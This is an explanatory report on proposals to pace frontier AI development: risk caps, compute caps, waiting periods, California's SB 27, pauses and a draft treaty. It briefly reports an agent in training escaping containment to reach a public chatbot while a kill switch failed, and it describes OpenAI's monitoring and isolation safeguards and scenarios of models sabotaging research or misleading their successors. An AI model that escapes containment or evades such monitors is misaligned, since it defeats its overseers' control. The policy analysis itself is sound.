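On November 30, OpenAI's leaders proposed thresholds that all developers would share. *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each threshold. One proposed measure of progress is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI wants the first check to cover how well people can monitor a model, but has specified neither the threshold nor the evidence needed to pass. The education technology writer Downes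 (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits, which is a fair criticism until OpenAI supplies the numbers.

### A cap on monthly risk

The AI Futures Project proposes taking the decision away from the companies by having the government directly limit the existential risk each company may create, for example to 1% a month. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the risk from a company's plans for the coming period, and the government would take a weighted average of their estimates. If the average exceeded the limit, the company would have to change its plans, for example by training more slowly, monitoring its models more closely or withdrawing a model that had misbehaved.

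Like Gan's scenario, the group's example assumes an 18-month climb in capability and a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover if development proceeds at full speed. The group thinks this regime could reduce that chance to around 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. It says the remaining risk comes to roughly 1% a month for each of three frontier companies.

The arithmetic is correct. Three companies operating for 18 months make 54 company-months. If the risk in each is *p*, then

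(1 − *p*)⁵⁴ = 0.60

so *p* is about 0.94%. A limit of exactly 1% would allow a total risk of 42%. At full speed, the average would be about 2.5%.

The 18-month assumption is a weaker part of the example, because the climb takes that long at full speed and companies would probably take longer under the cap. If they took 30 months, a monthly limit of 1% per company would allow a total risk of 60%, and the limit would have to be 0.57% to keep the total at 40%. Adding a fourth company would also raise the total, to just over half in 18 months at 1% each. To control the total, a regulator would therefore need to set a risk budget for the whole climb and divide it among the companies. The monthly limits could still vary, and the AI Futures Project expects to allow more risk in the later, more dangerous months.

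Even 1% a month is a very high risk by the standards of other industries. The US aviation regulator allows a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. A 1% monthly risk is about 1 in 73,000 per hour, nearly 14,000 times as high, and the failure would be far worse than a plane crash. The AI Futures Project acknowledges this, but thinks companies might struggle to keep the risk down to even 1% while their models were changing so quickly.

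The assessors' estimates would be hard to check against experience. A company with a 3% monthly risk has a 69% chance of getting through a year without a catastrophe, so a safe year would be weak evidence that its risk was only 1%. Assessors would also have to agree on when a takeover had become irreversible. If they waited for an obvious sign, the government might already be unable to act. An earlier sign, such as a chief executive losing the power to shut down the company's data center, would be more useful but harder to agree on.

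### Can safety cases set the pace?

Alek Westover (2026) objects to this approach in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*. He argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model is safe once it is capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to make judgments without a principled basis while companies pressed them for approval. He expects companies to continue dangerous work with official approval.

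In principle, a lack of good safety cases would make the system stricter, because developers without one would have to stop. Westover doubts that this would happen in practice. Anthropic gave his view some support in February 2026, when it still reached a decision with a small staff survey as its main evidence. Independent assessors might have been firmer, but they would have had the same poor evidence.

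His other main objection is that stopping at a threshold may be too late. He compares it to driving toward a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even if the driver knows where the edge is, the brakes may work more slowly than expected.

Suppose that a company needs six months to build the safeguards for a dangerous capability, and that its models improve as fast as Anthropic's, which gain 29 points a year on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index. Its models would gain about 14.5 points in those six months. The company would have to start work while its models were still that far below the danger level, or else halt for up to six months on reaching it. An earlier warning threshold would help, and Anthropic says that adding one may be sensible. But Anthropic gave up its fixed buffer in 2024 because it could not say how large the buffer should be, and that problem remains.

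Westover adds that even a perfect test of whether a release would cause harm would be a poor guide to the right pace. A company that stops just short of building a dangerous model may already have the methods for making it, and someone could steal them. Rivals may not believe a promise to stop later, whereas slowing down now shows that a company is serious. Companies might also avoid releasing models or running risky tests, so the public would know less about what AI can do.

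These points count more against rules that cover only releases than against the monthly cap, which covers everything a company does. OpenAI's reviews also begin during research. But the AI Futures Project concedes that theft is hard to include in a monthly estimate. If a company's security is poor, staying at a lower level of capability may reduce the danger by leaving less to steal, but the company would get little credit for that.

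Supporters of risk-based rules reply that a general slowdown is a crude way to reduce risk. A risk limit would give a company a reason to withdraw a model caught trying to give its successor the wrong goals, whereas a slowdown would leave that model in place. A risk limit would also give the company a reason to choose a safer design, such as one whose reasoning people can read, even if it needed ten times as much compute. Under a compute cap, that design would use up the company's allowance faster. Harmless work could continue at full speed under a risk limit, which would give people more time with capable AI that could help with safety research.

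These benefits depend on assessors who can recognize the safer design and resist pressure from the company. The AI Futures Project doubts that an institution with such assessors would be easy to build. It also warns that a government could use subjective assessments to punish a company it disliked, and that a monthly limit may not encourage research that takes years to produce benefits.

The two sides are closer on what to do first. Westover wants simple restrictions on AI research now, while researchers develop a science of risk assessment. The AI Futures Project considers a well-run risk cap the best system, but would generally start with measures that are easier to enforce. It puts the cap last because the cap needs the most preparation.

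## Caps on research compute and waiting periods

A regulator can slow AI development without deciding whether any particular model is safe. A compute cap limits the share of a company's compute that may go to capability research. A waiting period stops a company from using a new model to improve later ones for a set time. Auditors can check compliance by counting chips and days, so these rules need less preparation than a limit on risk. But both rules slow harmless research, and a company could obey them and still build something dangerous.

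### Minimum shares for customers and safety

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed limiting capability research by requiring companies to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research. This would leave at most 5% for capability research, while companies would keep earning money from their existing models.

Regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, so the group would require companies to publish the results and code of everything they run on the safety share. Companies could leave out only approved material, such as code that reveals a model's design. A company that used this compute to find a better training method would pay for the whole search and then have to give the method to its rivals. Auditors would mainly need to check that the company had published the work.

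If safety researchers had to publish their work, they might avoid using the company's newest code and methods so as not to reveal them, which could make the research less useful. The group therefore suggests starting with a safety share of about 5%, letting researchers ask auditors for more secrecy in specific cases, and raising the share to 25% once the arrangement works. In its modeling, the group still assumes that the safety research would advance capability as much as another 5% of compute would.

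### The 15% cap

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, November 2026) proposed directly capping the share of compute that companies use for capability research, and estimated the effect of a 15% cap. Capability research includes any work that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. This covers training, experiments, generating training data, and running AI agents that help with any of these. Companies could use the rest of their compute to serve customers, do safety research or protect against misuse.

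Larsen and Dean illustrate the change with an imaginary company. Their example uses a cap of 20%.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Serving customers, with the data also used for training | 2% | 1% |
| Safety and other research | 4% | 11% |
| Detecting misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Customer data that goes into training counts toward the cap, so the company's capability share falls from 66% to 20%. The "before" column is plausible because at least one frontier developer spends 73% or more of its compute budget on things other than serving paying customers.

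### How a company would prove its figures

Rivals and regulators have no reason to trust a company's own claim that it has cut its research. Larsen and Dean propose "verified compute allocation disclosures," which work in four steps:

1. **Log the work.** The company records every job on its chips, including who started it, the type of chip and how long it ran. For research jobs, it also records the code and data, and any AI agents the job started.
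2. **Classify it.** AI models and people sort the jobs into capability research and everything else. The company converts hours on different chips into a common unit, such as hours on an H100, and estimates how much compute was idle.
3. **Publish the shares.** On the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) suggest doing this every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that the company did not count as capability research.
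4. **Audit them.** An independent auditor checks the figures and lists any discrepancies it could not resolve.

The random sample makes large-scale mislabeling risky. Projects that use more compute are more likely to appear in it. If 10% of the compute in the sampled category went to capability research, 30 random picks would include at least one mislabeled project 96% of the time (1 − 0.9³⁰). If only 2% did, the chance would be 45%. Someone would still have to recognize from the company's description that the project was mislabeled.

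Dean and Larsen want companies to publish the figures in documents where a false statement has legal consequences, ideally their financial reports. Chief executives and boards would then have a reason to check the figures themselves, but a few employees could still deceive them.

Dean and Larsen argue that a determined company could get around the basic version of these steps, but that stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, a company could report using 15% of its compute for research and actually use 21%. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, the company's research would be about 18% faster than the cap was meant to allow.

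### Ways around a cap

Larsen and Dean admit that they have no crisp definition of capability research. A better way to detect mistakes in a model's reasoning, for example, could be a safety tool or a training method. Their rule counts such work as capability research, which closes a loophole but also discourages useful safety work. A company near its cap might drop a safety project because the work would also improve its models.

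Serving customers can also help research. Companies learn from how people use their models, and a friendly outside firm could pose as a customer, generate training data with a company's model, and sell the data back to the company. The AI Futures Project's August proposal would ban companies from training on customer data or buying AI-generated data. Auditors would have trouble enforcing the ban where a company has promised customers not to keep records of their conversations.

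A cap on compute also doesn't limit how much researchers achieve with it. If a new method makes each chip twice as productive, 15% of compute does the work that 30% did before. Under the August proposal, the government would therefore measure frontier capability, using something like the Epoch Capabilities Index along with private tests, and tighten the caps if progress remained too fast.

The cap is a share of a company's total compute, which is growing, so a company that doubles its compute is allowed to double its capability research, provided it finds a use for the rest. Auditors would also have to decide how much idle compute to count, or a company could raise its research allowance by owning chips it hardly uses.

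### Waiting before a new model joins the research

Amodei wants the law to draw a line somewhere between AI's routine help with research and AI that builds its successor without people. In a passage of his November essay that Lifland quotes, he proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable frontier model to improve future ones. A government agency could later make the period much longer.

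Anthropic will voluntarily try a shorter wait of 14 days between training each model that "advances the frontier" and using it in capability research, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Amodei calls this a small first step toward a speed limit.

The AI Futures Project had suggested a much stricter rule in August that would let companies do AI research only with models that had finished training at least nine months earlier. A "freeze" would instead ban the use of any model above a fixed level of capability.

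Waiting periods have some advantages that compute caps lack. They would delay the point at which a model with hidden bad intentions could sabotage research or influence how the company trained its successor. Companies would also have a reason to release new models to the public before using them for their own research, so outsiders would find out earlier what the models could do. The rule would be a small burden if AI turned out to be of limited use in research, so people who doubt that AI will greatly accelerate research have less reason to oppose it.

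The rule depends on what counts as a new model. If it covers only "significantly" more capable ones, a company could make many small improvements and argue that none qualified. If it covers every improvement, auditors would have to track constant changes. They would also need to decide which uses of a model count as research, and probably make exceptions for testing and safety work.

Auditors cannot enforce a waiting period without knowing how a company is using all of its chips. Lifland (2026) points out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a company could run the restricted model on hidden compute or use another company's new model. He considers verified accounts of compute use necessary for nearly every method of pacing less extreme than switching off the chips.

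### Anthropic's six-week delay

On November 30, Amodei also announced that Anthropic had postponed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model against theft and improve its alignment. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026), which quotes TechCrunch, reports that the start moved from November to January. Ortutay's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Amodei said no security incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would wait longer if necessary.

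Amodei called six weeks "very substantial," since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland estimates that the wait will delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect. Both claims can be true because Anthropic did not stop its research. The next model may well arrive six weeks late, but staff can use the time to find better methods, so the training run will accomplish more.

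Lifland calls such a buildup of unused methods a "software overhang." If a regulator delayed only training runs, companies could advance suddenly when the runs resumed, and someone could steal the methods in the meantime. The six weeks could still be worthwhile for Anthropic if its security and alignment work succeeds, even if the field as a whole doesn't slow down.

### How much time the rules would buy

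Forecasters at the AI Futures Project have estimated how long each rule would delay two milestones: AI that fully automates AI research, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. Larsen and Dean estimate how long the compute cap would delay an "intelligence explosion," the rapid acceleration that could follow once AI does the research.

| Measure | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
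|---|---|---|
| 15% cap from January 2027 | About a year (to an intelligence explosion) | No separate estimate |
| 60- to 90-day wait from January 2027 | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14-day wait throughout the acceleration | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| Six-week delay of one pre-training run | 2 to 3 days (to dangerous capabilities) | No separate estimate |

The waiting periods delay the first milestone by roughly their own length and the second by about twice that. The delays add up because each generation of models is used to develop the next. Lifland's estimate for the 60- to 90-day wait makes the generous assumption that the rule covers every small improvement, and he wants a longer period.

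The forecasters use a computer model in which capability depends on training compute and on software, meaning how much a company gets out of each chip. Software improves through research, which requires experiments, people and AI agents. Each improvement makes the next one harder to find. They run the model with many combinations of assumptions and report the median delay.

In one version of this model, a company that lost 90% of its research compute, and whose resources then stayed constant, would take about six times as long to reach a given level of capability. The uncertainty is large, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8 times. The slowdown is less than tenfold because researchers keep finding ways to do more with the remaining chips.

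Cutting capability research from 64% to 15% of compute is a 4.3-fold reduction. The same relationship implies that progress would take about three times as long, with a range of 2.2 to 3.7. Six months of progress would then take 13 to 22 months, a delay of 7 to 16 months. This agrees with the estimate of about a year, but it isn't independent evidence because it comes from the same model. The main uncertainties are how fast software is improving now and how much that improvement depends on experiments. The forecasters estimated that dependence partly by polling AI researchers.

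A simpler calculation also gives about a year. If a company's total compute grows fourfold a year, 15% of it will equal the original 64% after 12.6 months:

ln(64 ÷ 15) ÷ ln 4 = 1.05 years

Once the company's research compute returns to its level before the cap, it follows its old growth path about a year late. If its compute grew only 2.5-fold a year, as recent chip sales have, returning to that level would take 19 months.

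A constant cap therefore delays progress without permanently slowing it. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) argues that halving the growth rate of compute would halve the growth rate of AI time horizons. To achieve that with a cap while total compute grew fourfold a year, a regulator would have to halve the permitted share every year, from 15% to 7.5% and then to 3.75%. The paper assumes that better software alone cannot make progress keep accelerating. If it can, even a shrinking cap could fail.

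Larsen and Dean think a year would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover. They want governments to use the year to negotiate something more durable.

### Slowing the early or the late stages

The table below uses Gan's equation for the pace of AI development to show when each rule has its effect, though Gan did not model these rules himself. Each rule applies from the start of his 18-month climb in capability, during which AI's help makes research ten times as productive. The cap cuts capability research from 64% to 15% of compute. Under the waiting periods, researchers can use only models that are at least three months old in one case and at least nine months old in the other.

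| Rule | Months for the lower half of the climb | Months for the upper half | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.1 | 2.9 | 18.0 |
| 15% cap | 23.4 | 3.7 | 27.1 |
| 90-day wait | 17.1 | 4.4 | 21.5 |
| Nine-month model age | 19.6 | 6.0 | 25.6 |
| 15% cap and 90-day wait | 25.3 | 5.2 | 30.5 |

The cap causes a longer total delay than either waiting period, but almost all of the delay comes early. The cap halves the company's pace immediately, and then the company's growing compute makes up for much of the cut. By the end of the climb, its pace is about 80% of what it would have been at the same capability without the cap.

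A waiting period has little effect at first, because a three-month-old model is nearly as good as a new one. Near the end, models can advance through half of the climb in three months, so researchers using older models are at a serious disadvantage. The nine-month rule doubles the time the upper half of the climb takes.

If AI made research only twice as productive instead of ten times, the waiting periods would cause much less delay, while the delay from the cap would stay about the same. The real effects also depend on how often companies finish new models, which this calculation leaves out.

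The AI Futures Project thinks that time is more valuable late in the acceleration, because going too fast is more dangerous then and researchers have more capable AI to study and to help them. This favors waiting periods. But a cap works as soon as it begins, which matters if the acceleration is already under way or if the government might later abandon the policy.

In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), Lifland and Dean, posting as elifland and romeo, rate compute caps as equal to or slightly better than deployment lags overall. They would ideally use both, but if they had to choose, they would support whichever was much easier to adopt. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger would rather restrict companies' internal use of new models than reallocate compute.

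### California's SB 27

On December 7, 2026, California state senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which combines a cap on research compute with a waiting period. Its sponsors are the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and two advocacy groups, Encode AI and the Secure AI Project, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. The bill is a proposal, and the legislative session begins in earnest on January 4, 2027, according to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*.

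Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, describe the main provisions, which would take effect on April 1, 2027:

- **Compute cap.** A developer could use only a certain percentage of its compute for frontier research. This applies to developers that spent more than $1 billion on such research in the past year and have trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP.
- **Waiting period.** For a certain time after changing a frontier model, a developer could train it, test it, serve it to customers or use it for safety and security, but could not use it for frontier research.

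The bill does not yet specify the percentage or the length of the wait. The wait would run from the developer's last change to the model, so every update would restart it. From July 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services could also limit progress in other ways or require a minimum share of compute for safety.

Lifland and his colleagues support the bill and have advised the Secure AI Project on it. They think it could delay AI development by a year or so, "quite optimistically." Their biggest concern about its wording is that both rules exempt models trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP. That is half the compute used to train GPT-4 and a fiftieth of the largest training run with a public estimate. But training methods have improved so much that a new model below the limit could probably beat the older, larger models that researchers would be allowed to use. A company could then do its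 research with small models and avoid much of the slowdown. They recommend removing or revising the exemption.

Developers would have to report how they use their compute, but independent verification would not begin until October 2028, 18 months after the cap, and the regulator would have no power to audit them before then. Developers could also choose the method of counting computing operations that makes their research share look smallest. Startups could do research with a large developer's newest model without any wait, then pass on their findings.

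For each day of each violation, fines could reach $1 million or a percentage of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. The bill also leaves this percentage blank. The percentage matters a great deal because $1 million is small compared with Anthropic's revenue, which was about $185 million a day in the third quarter of 2026.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, also endorses SB 27. He says he would not have endorsed such a bill a year earlier, because he feared California would implement it badly or too aggressively. He changed his mind because he thinks recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away. Some OpenAI employees also support the bill. Another employee, who writes as Roon, likes other parts of it but worries about limiting research to a fraction of a company's compute.

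Even if the law took effect in April, which would be very soon for a new law, it might be too late. One of the AI Futures Project's forecasters has a median date of May 2027 for AI that matches the best human researchers, and the others there who analyzed the bill expect it later that year. If the May date is right, a 90-day wait that began in April would barely have affected research before AI reached that level. The compute cap would slow research immediately, but only if the legislature chose a low percentage and companies obeyed it for 18 months without outside verification.

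## Pauses and bans

California's SB 27 would slow AI research but let it continue. Other proposals would stop it, either for a set time or until developers can show that stronger models are safe. The best-known example is the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter. More recent ones include a December 2026 plan from the AI Futures Project and a draft treaty, published with a commentary in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

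| Proposal | When it starts | What stops | How long | What allows a restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 letter | Immediately | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | No test, but developers would write shared safety rules in the meantime |
| Draft treaty | When the United States and China agree | Large training runs, and research that leads toward superintelligence | Possibly decades | Years of success in alignment research, among other conditions |
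| AI Futures Project's plan | As soon as possible | AI research and development in the United States | Until talks with China succeed or fail | A deal to slow down together, or China's refusal to make one |

No government has put any of these into effect. But in 2026 OpenAI twice stopped some of its own training, once for two weeks and once for eleven days.

### The 2023 letter and its critics

The letter called for a pause that outsiders could verify and that covered every important developer. If developers did not agree quickly, it said governments should impose a moratorium. Developers and independent experts would spend the six months writing safety protocols, which outside experts would then audit. More than 30,000 people signed, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, who announced his own AI company, xAI, that July.

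The critics had different complaints. Amodei thought developers would have had nothing useful to do with the time. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been warning about superintelligence for about two decades, did not sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and other researchers objected that the letter focused on imaginary future systems and neglected the harm AI products were already doing. Sam Altman said the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed.

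A six-month pause would also have been hard for outsiders to detect. GPT-4 stayed at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year even though nobody paused, so six months without a better public model would not have shown that developers had paused.

### A treaty against superintelligence

Scher and his colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded. Their draft defines superintelligence as AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity." Since nobody knows how much more progress would produce such a system, they set the limits on training far below today's frontier:

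- **Above 10²⁴ FLOP:** banned. This is a twentieth of the compute used to train GPT-4 and a five-hundredth of that used for Grok 4.
- **From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP:** allowed with official approval and monitoring, using only methods on an approved list.
- **Below 10²² FLOP:** unrestricted.

Anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. The limit is that low so that nobody can do a large training run in secret. At full speed, 16 H100s would reach the ban's threshold in

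10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ per second) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds, or two years

Chips run at perhaps half of full speed in real training, so a small hidden cluster would take about four years to reach the ban's threshold. The same cluster could pass the lower threshold for monitoring in a week or two, so it could evade the monitoring rule but not easily the ban.

The draft also bans research into better training methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. Grok 4 used about 500 times the compute the draft allows, so at that rate researchers could match it with a legal training run in under six years. A single invention can also save years. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute required about sevenfold. Scher and colleagues dislike banning research but see no other way to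 make the limits last. They think enforcement is possible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and inspectors could interview them.

People could keep using existing models, and narrow systems such as self-driving cars would stay legal. The United States and China would lead the coalition. Members would respond to violations with diplomacy and sanctions at first, and could eventually act to disrupt a forbidden project.

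The authors think the halt could last decades because they expect alignment to be hard and mistakes to be permanent. Today's models are too weak to take over, so researchers can learn from failures. Once a model is strong enough to take over, researchers have only one chance to find out whether their methods still work. The authors concede that a few years of safety research by AI might be enough, but they consider it irresponsible to rely on this. Their suggested conditions for restarting include a long record of solved alignment problems, agreement among experts that the methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored project to continue the work. Governments could add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power.

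In 2025, the authors believed the treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, but they saw no political will to do so. They warned that waiting would make it harder. Once AI can do much of the work of AI development, governments have to control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones, which requires more intrusive inspections. Anthropic estimates that Claude already leads about a quarter of the company's AI research and development, so a treaty signed now would probably need those extra controls.

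### Pause first, then negotiate

The AI Futures Project wants the United States to pause AI development without waiting for a treaty. In August, some of its members thought it clearly good to begin slowing AI aggressively right away, while others thought it neutral or only slightly good. By December 1, after METR's findings at Anthropic, Lifland was calling for a pause on AI research and development "as soon as possible." He wants to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China's government seemed determined to race anyway, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing their lead, while the United States tried to slow China by other means.

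The August proposals include a simple way to enforce a pause. The government would require companies to use all their compute to serve outside customers, and auditors would check that they did. Chips that customers did not need would stand idle. The group thinks the government could do this with almost no preparation. Companies could still stockpile training data before the pause, and their staff could find ways to run existing models more efficiently. An international pause would be harder to enforce, and without preparation, countries might have to switch off most of their AI chips.

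This version of a pause leaves AI companies no compute for their own safety research, which is a serious drawback. Outside researchers could still pay to use the models, but they could not run experiments on unreleased ones. The AI Futures Project would like to reserve some compute for safety, but auditors would then have to distinguish safety research from capability research, which would complicate an otherwise simple pause.

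### A federal bill and a lawsuit

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason magazine objected that the bill would cover systems people already use (*Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, November 2026).

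With any ban that relies on warning signs, a broad list of traits includes useful products, but a narrow list may let developers get very close to superintelligence before the ban applies. The draft treaty avoids this problem by limiting new training and leaving existing models alone. The bill has not become law. In November, Casar named a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement as a priority for the next Congress. That ban would still let companies build stronger models, but people would have to do more of the research.

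On November 12, nonprofits including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (November 2026), the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites warnings by the companies' own leaders. If the plaintiffs won, the order would bind the defendants but not their Chinese rivals. A judge might also have to decide what evidence of safety would justify lifting the order, which experts disagree about.

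### OpenAI's August pause

OpenAI began stopping work immediately after the attack on Hugging Face in July. It shut down frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that reached the internet, then decided case by case what could resume.

The second trigger was OpenAI's Astra model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company announced on August 7 that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in the model. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had committed it to pausing development at that level, and the pause that followed was the company's first for safety reasons.

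The pause was partial. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. When it disclosed this on August 18, it was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run and many other jobs involving Astra. Smaller training runs continued, partly to test the new safeguards.

OpenAI made several changes before resuming. It imposed stricter isolation on the code that models write and separated risky jobs from the internet, so that a single breach would not be enough for a model to escape. It also extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. Detectors now check the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators, which alert staff if they find a likely breach of a critical security boundary.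 OpenAI expects staff to stop the job unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

Anthropic said at the time that its own safeguards prevented the kind of behavior that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Two weeks later, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had also paused some advanced training.

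### The September stop

The second pause came after an agent in training contacted a public chatbot on September 20, about a month after OpenAI described its new safeguards. The agent's task was to search a stored copy of the web, and OpenAI's safety case for the run assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. The company took more than two and a half hours to stop the run, and TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI's kill switch failed.

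This time OpenAI's pause was much broader. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the company paused all training and evaluation of its most capable models, and all other use of them with tools. Before restarting, staff had to confirm that they had closed the gap and attack the system themselves to look for others.

OpenAI resumed AI training on October 1, after an eleven-day pause, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). OpenAI announced this on October 23. Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, reports that its frontier models no longer have any internet access during training. OpenAI also has its strongest models test the containment continually, and a central system can now stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

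### What the pauses cost

OpenAI has not published a total, but it says the security work caused "great cost and delays to frontier research." The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the company will not charge customers for the extra compute its monitoring uses. *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026) reports that Altman said in August that the next model would still arrive soon but that the pause would affect later releases.

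OpenAI probably lost little progress. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by about 14 points a year, so even if OpenAI had made no progress during the 25 days of the two pauses, it would have lost about one point, which is well within the uncertainty of a single model's score. It lost less than that because much of its research continued during the August pause.

But OpenAI was under pressure not to fall behind. In the second quarter, it had an operating loss of $12.3 billion on revenue of $6.7 billion, and some investors were disappointed that its revenue was growing more slowly than Anthropic's. 刘 also reports that people online suspected a company could use safety as an excuse for a training run that had gone badly. This is unlikely for the September pause, given the published incident. For August, outsiders had to rely mostly on OpenAI's own account of the danger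 and the repairs.

### Does progress jump after a pause?

Opponents often argue that pauses create an overhang. Chip factories keep working and researchers keep having ideas during a pause, so developers can advance suddenly when it ends. The size of the jump depends on what the rules allow at that point.

A company whose compute grows fourfold a year can stop capability research for a year and then repeat its old path with a quarter of its former share of compute, as in Gan's learn-then-replay policy. If it returns to its full share instead, it has four times as much research compute at each stage as it had on the old path.

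In Gan's scenario of an 18-month climb in capability, quadrupling research compute doubles the pace. The table shows what happens if the company pauses for a year at the start of the climb.

| Share of compute for capability research after the pause | Length of the climb after restart | Delay to the final model |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% (repeats the old path) | 18.0 months | 12.0 months |
| 15% | 17.0 months | 11.0 months |
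| 25% | 14.4 months | 8.4 months |
| 50% (same share as before) | 11.2 months | 5.2 months |

If there is no limit at the restart, the overhang cancels more than half of the delay. The company also gets through the upper half of the climb, where the models are most dangerous, in 2.1 months instead of 2.9. The 15% compute cap that Larsen and Dean proposed would preserve nearly all of the delay if it applied from the day the pause ended.

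A pause might also discourage investment in chips. If compute grew only 2.5-fold during the year and the company then returned to its full share, the delay would be 7.3 months instead of 5.2.

These figures assume that researchers find no better methods during the pause. If the pause covers only training, they may find many. By the draft treaty's estimate, a year of research makes each unit of compute three times as effective. The first training run after the pause could have 12 times the effective compute of the last one before it (4 × 3), which is a full year of normal progress in one step. If research stopped too, the increase would be fourfold, or about 56% of a year's progress (ln 4 ÷ ln 12). A pause on training alone therefore delays AI the least and produces the biggest jump.

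The overhang is a bigger problem for a long halt. If the world's compute grew 2.5-fold a year for ten years, it would increase almost 10,000-fold, and companies could use the chips for training if the agreement collapsed. The AI Futures Project calls such unused capacity "dry tinder." Scher and his colleagues considered dismantling the chips and the chip factories, which a country that broke the treaty might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided to keep the chips so that people could go on using existing AI, and to rely on monitoring and enforcement to prevent a sudden breakout.

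### Other objections

**Developers may waste the time.** OpenAI used its pauses for specific engineering jobs and finished enough of them to restart. But its August work missed the gap that an agent found in September. A short pause can help a company repair faults it knows about, and perhaps find a few more. There is less evidence that a pause of a few months would solve research problems such as explaining what happens inside a model. A longer pause would help more with those, provided safety researchers kept access to compute and the strongest models.

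**Less careful developers may catch up.** Scher and his colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. The AI Futures Project puts the current American lead at four to eight months, but estimates that catching up would take about a year, because Chinese developers learn from American models and methods, which would stop improving during the pause. A joint American and Chinese pause that was not enforced in other countries might last a couple of years before a developer elsewhere caught up.

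Supporters reply that the United States could restart before it lost its lead. It could also use the time to protect its models from theft, which might leave it further ahead than if it had kept going and China had stolen the results. This argument is plausible for a pause of several months, but it does not help a single company much. Leads at the frontier have rarely lasted more than three months, so OpenAI's 25 days were more than a quarter of a typical lead.

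Rivalry with authoritarian states is one of Amodei's main reasons for opposing a pause. He argues that they must not build powerful AI first. He also believes that developers can make AI safely and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise, but that promise depends on Anthropic's own judgment.

**People would wait longer for the benefits.** This is the hardest objection to answer, because any delay would hurt people who need treatments that only stronger AI could discover. People who use AI for everyday work would lose less, since all the proposals would let them keep using today's models. They might even get better service. In Gan's scenario, customers get 45% of a company's compute, so a pause that gave them all of it would more than double what they have.

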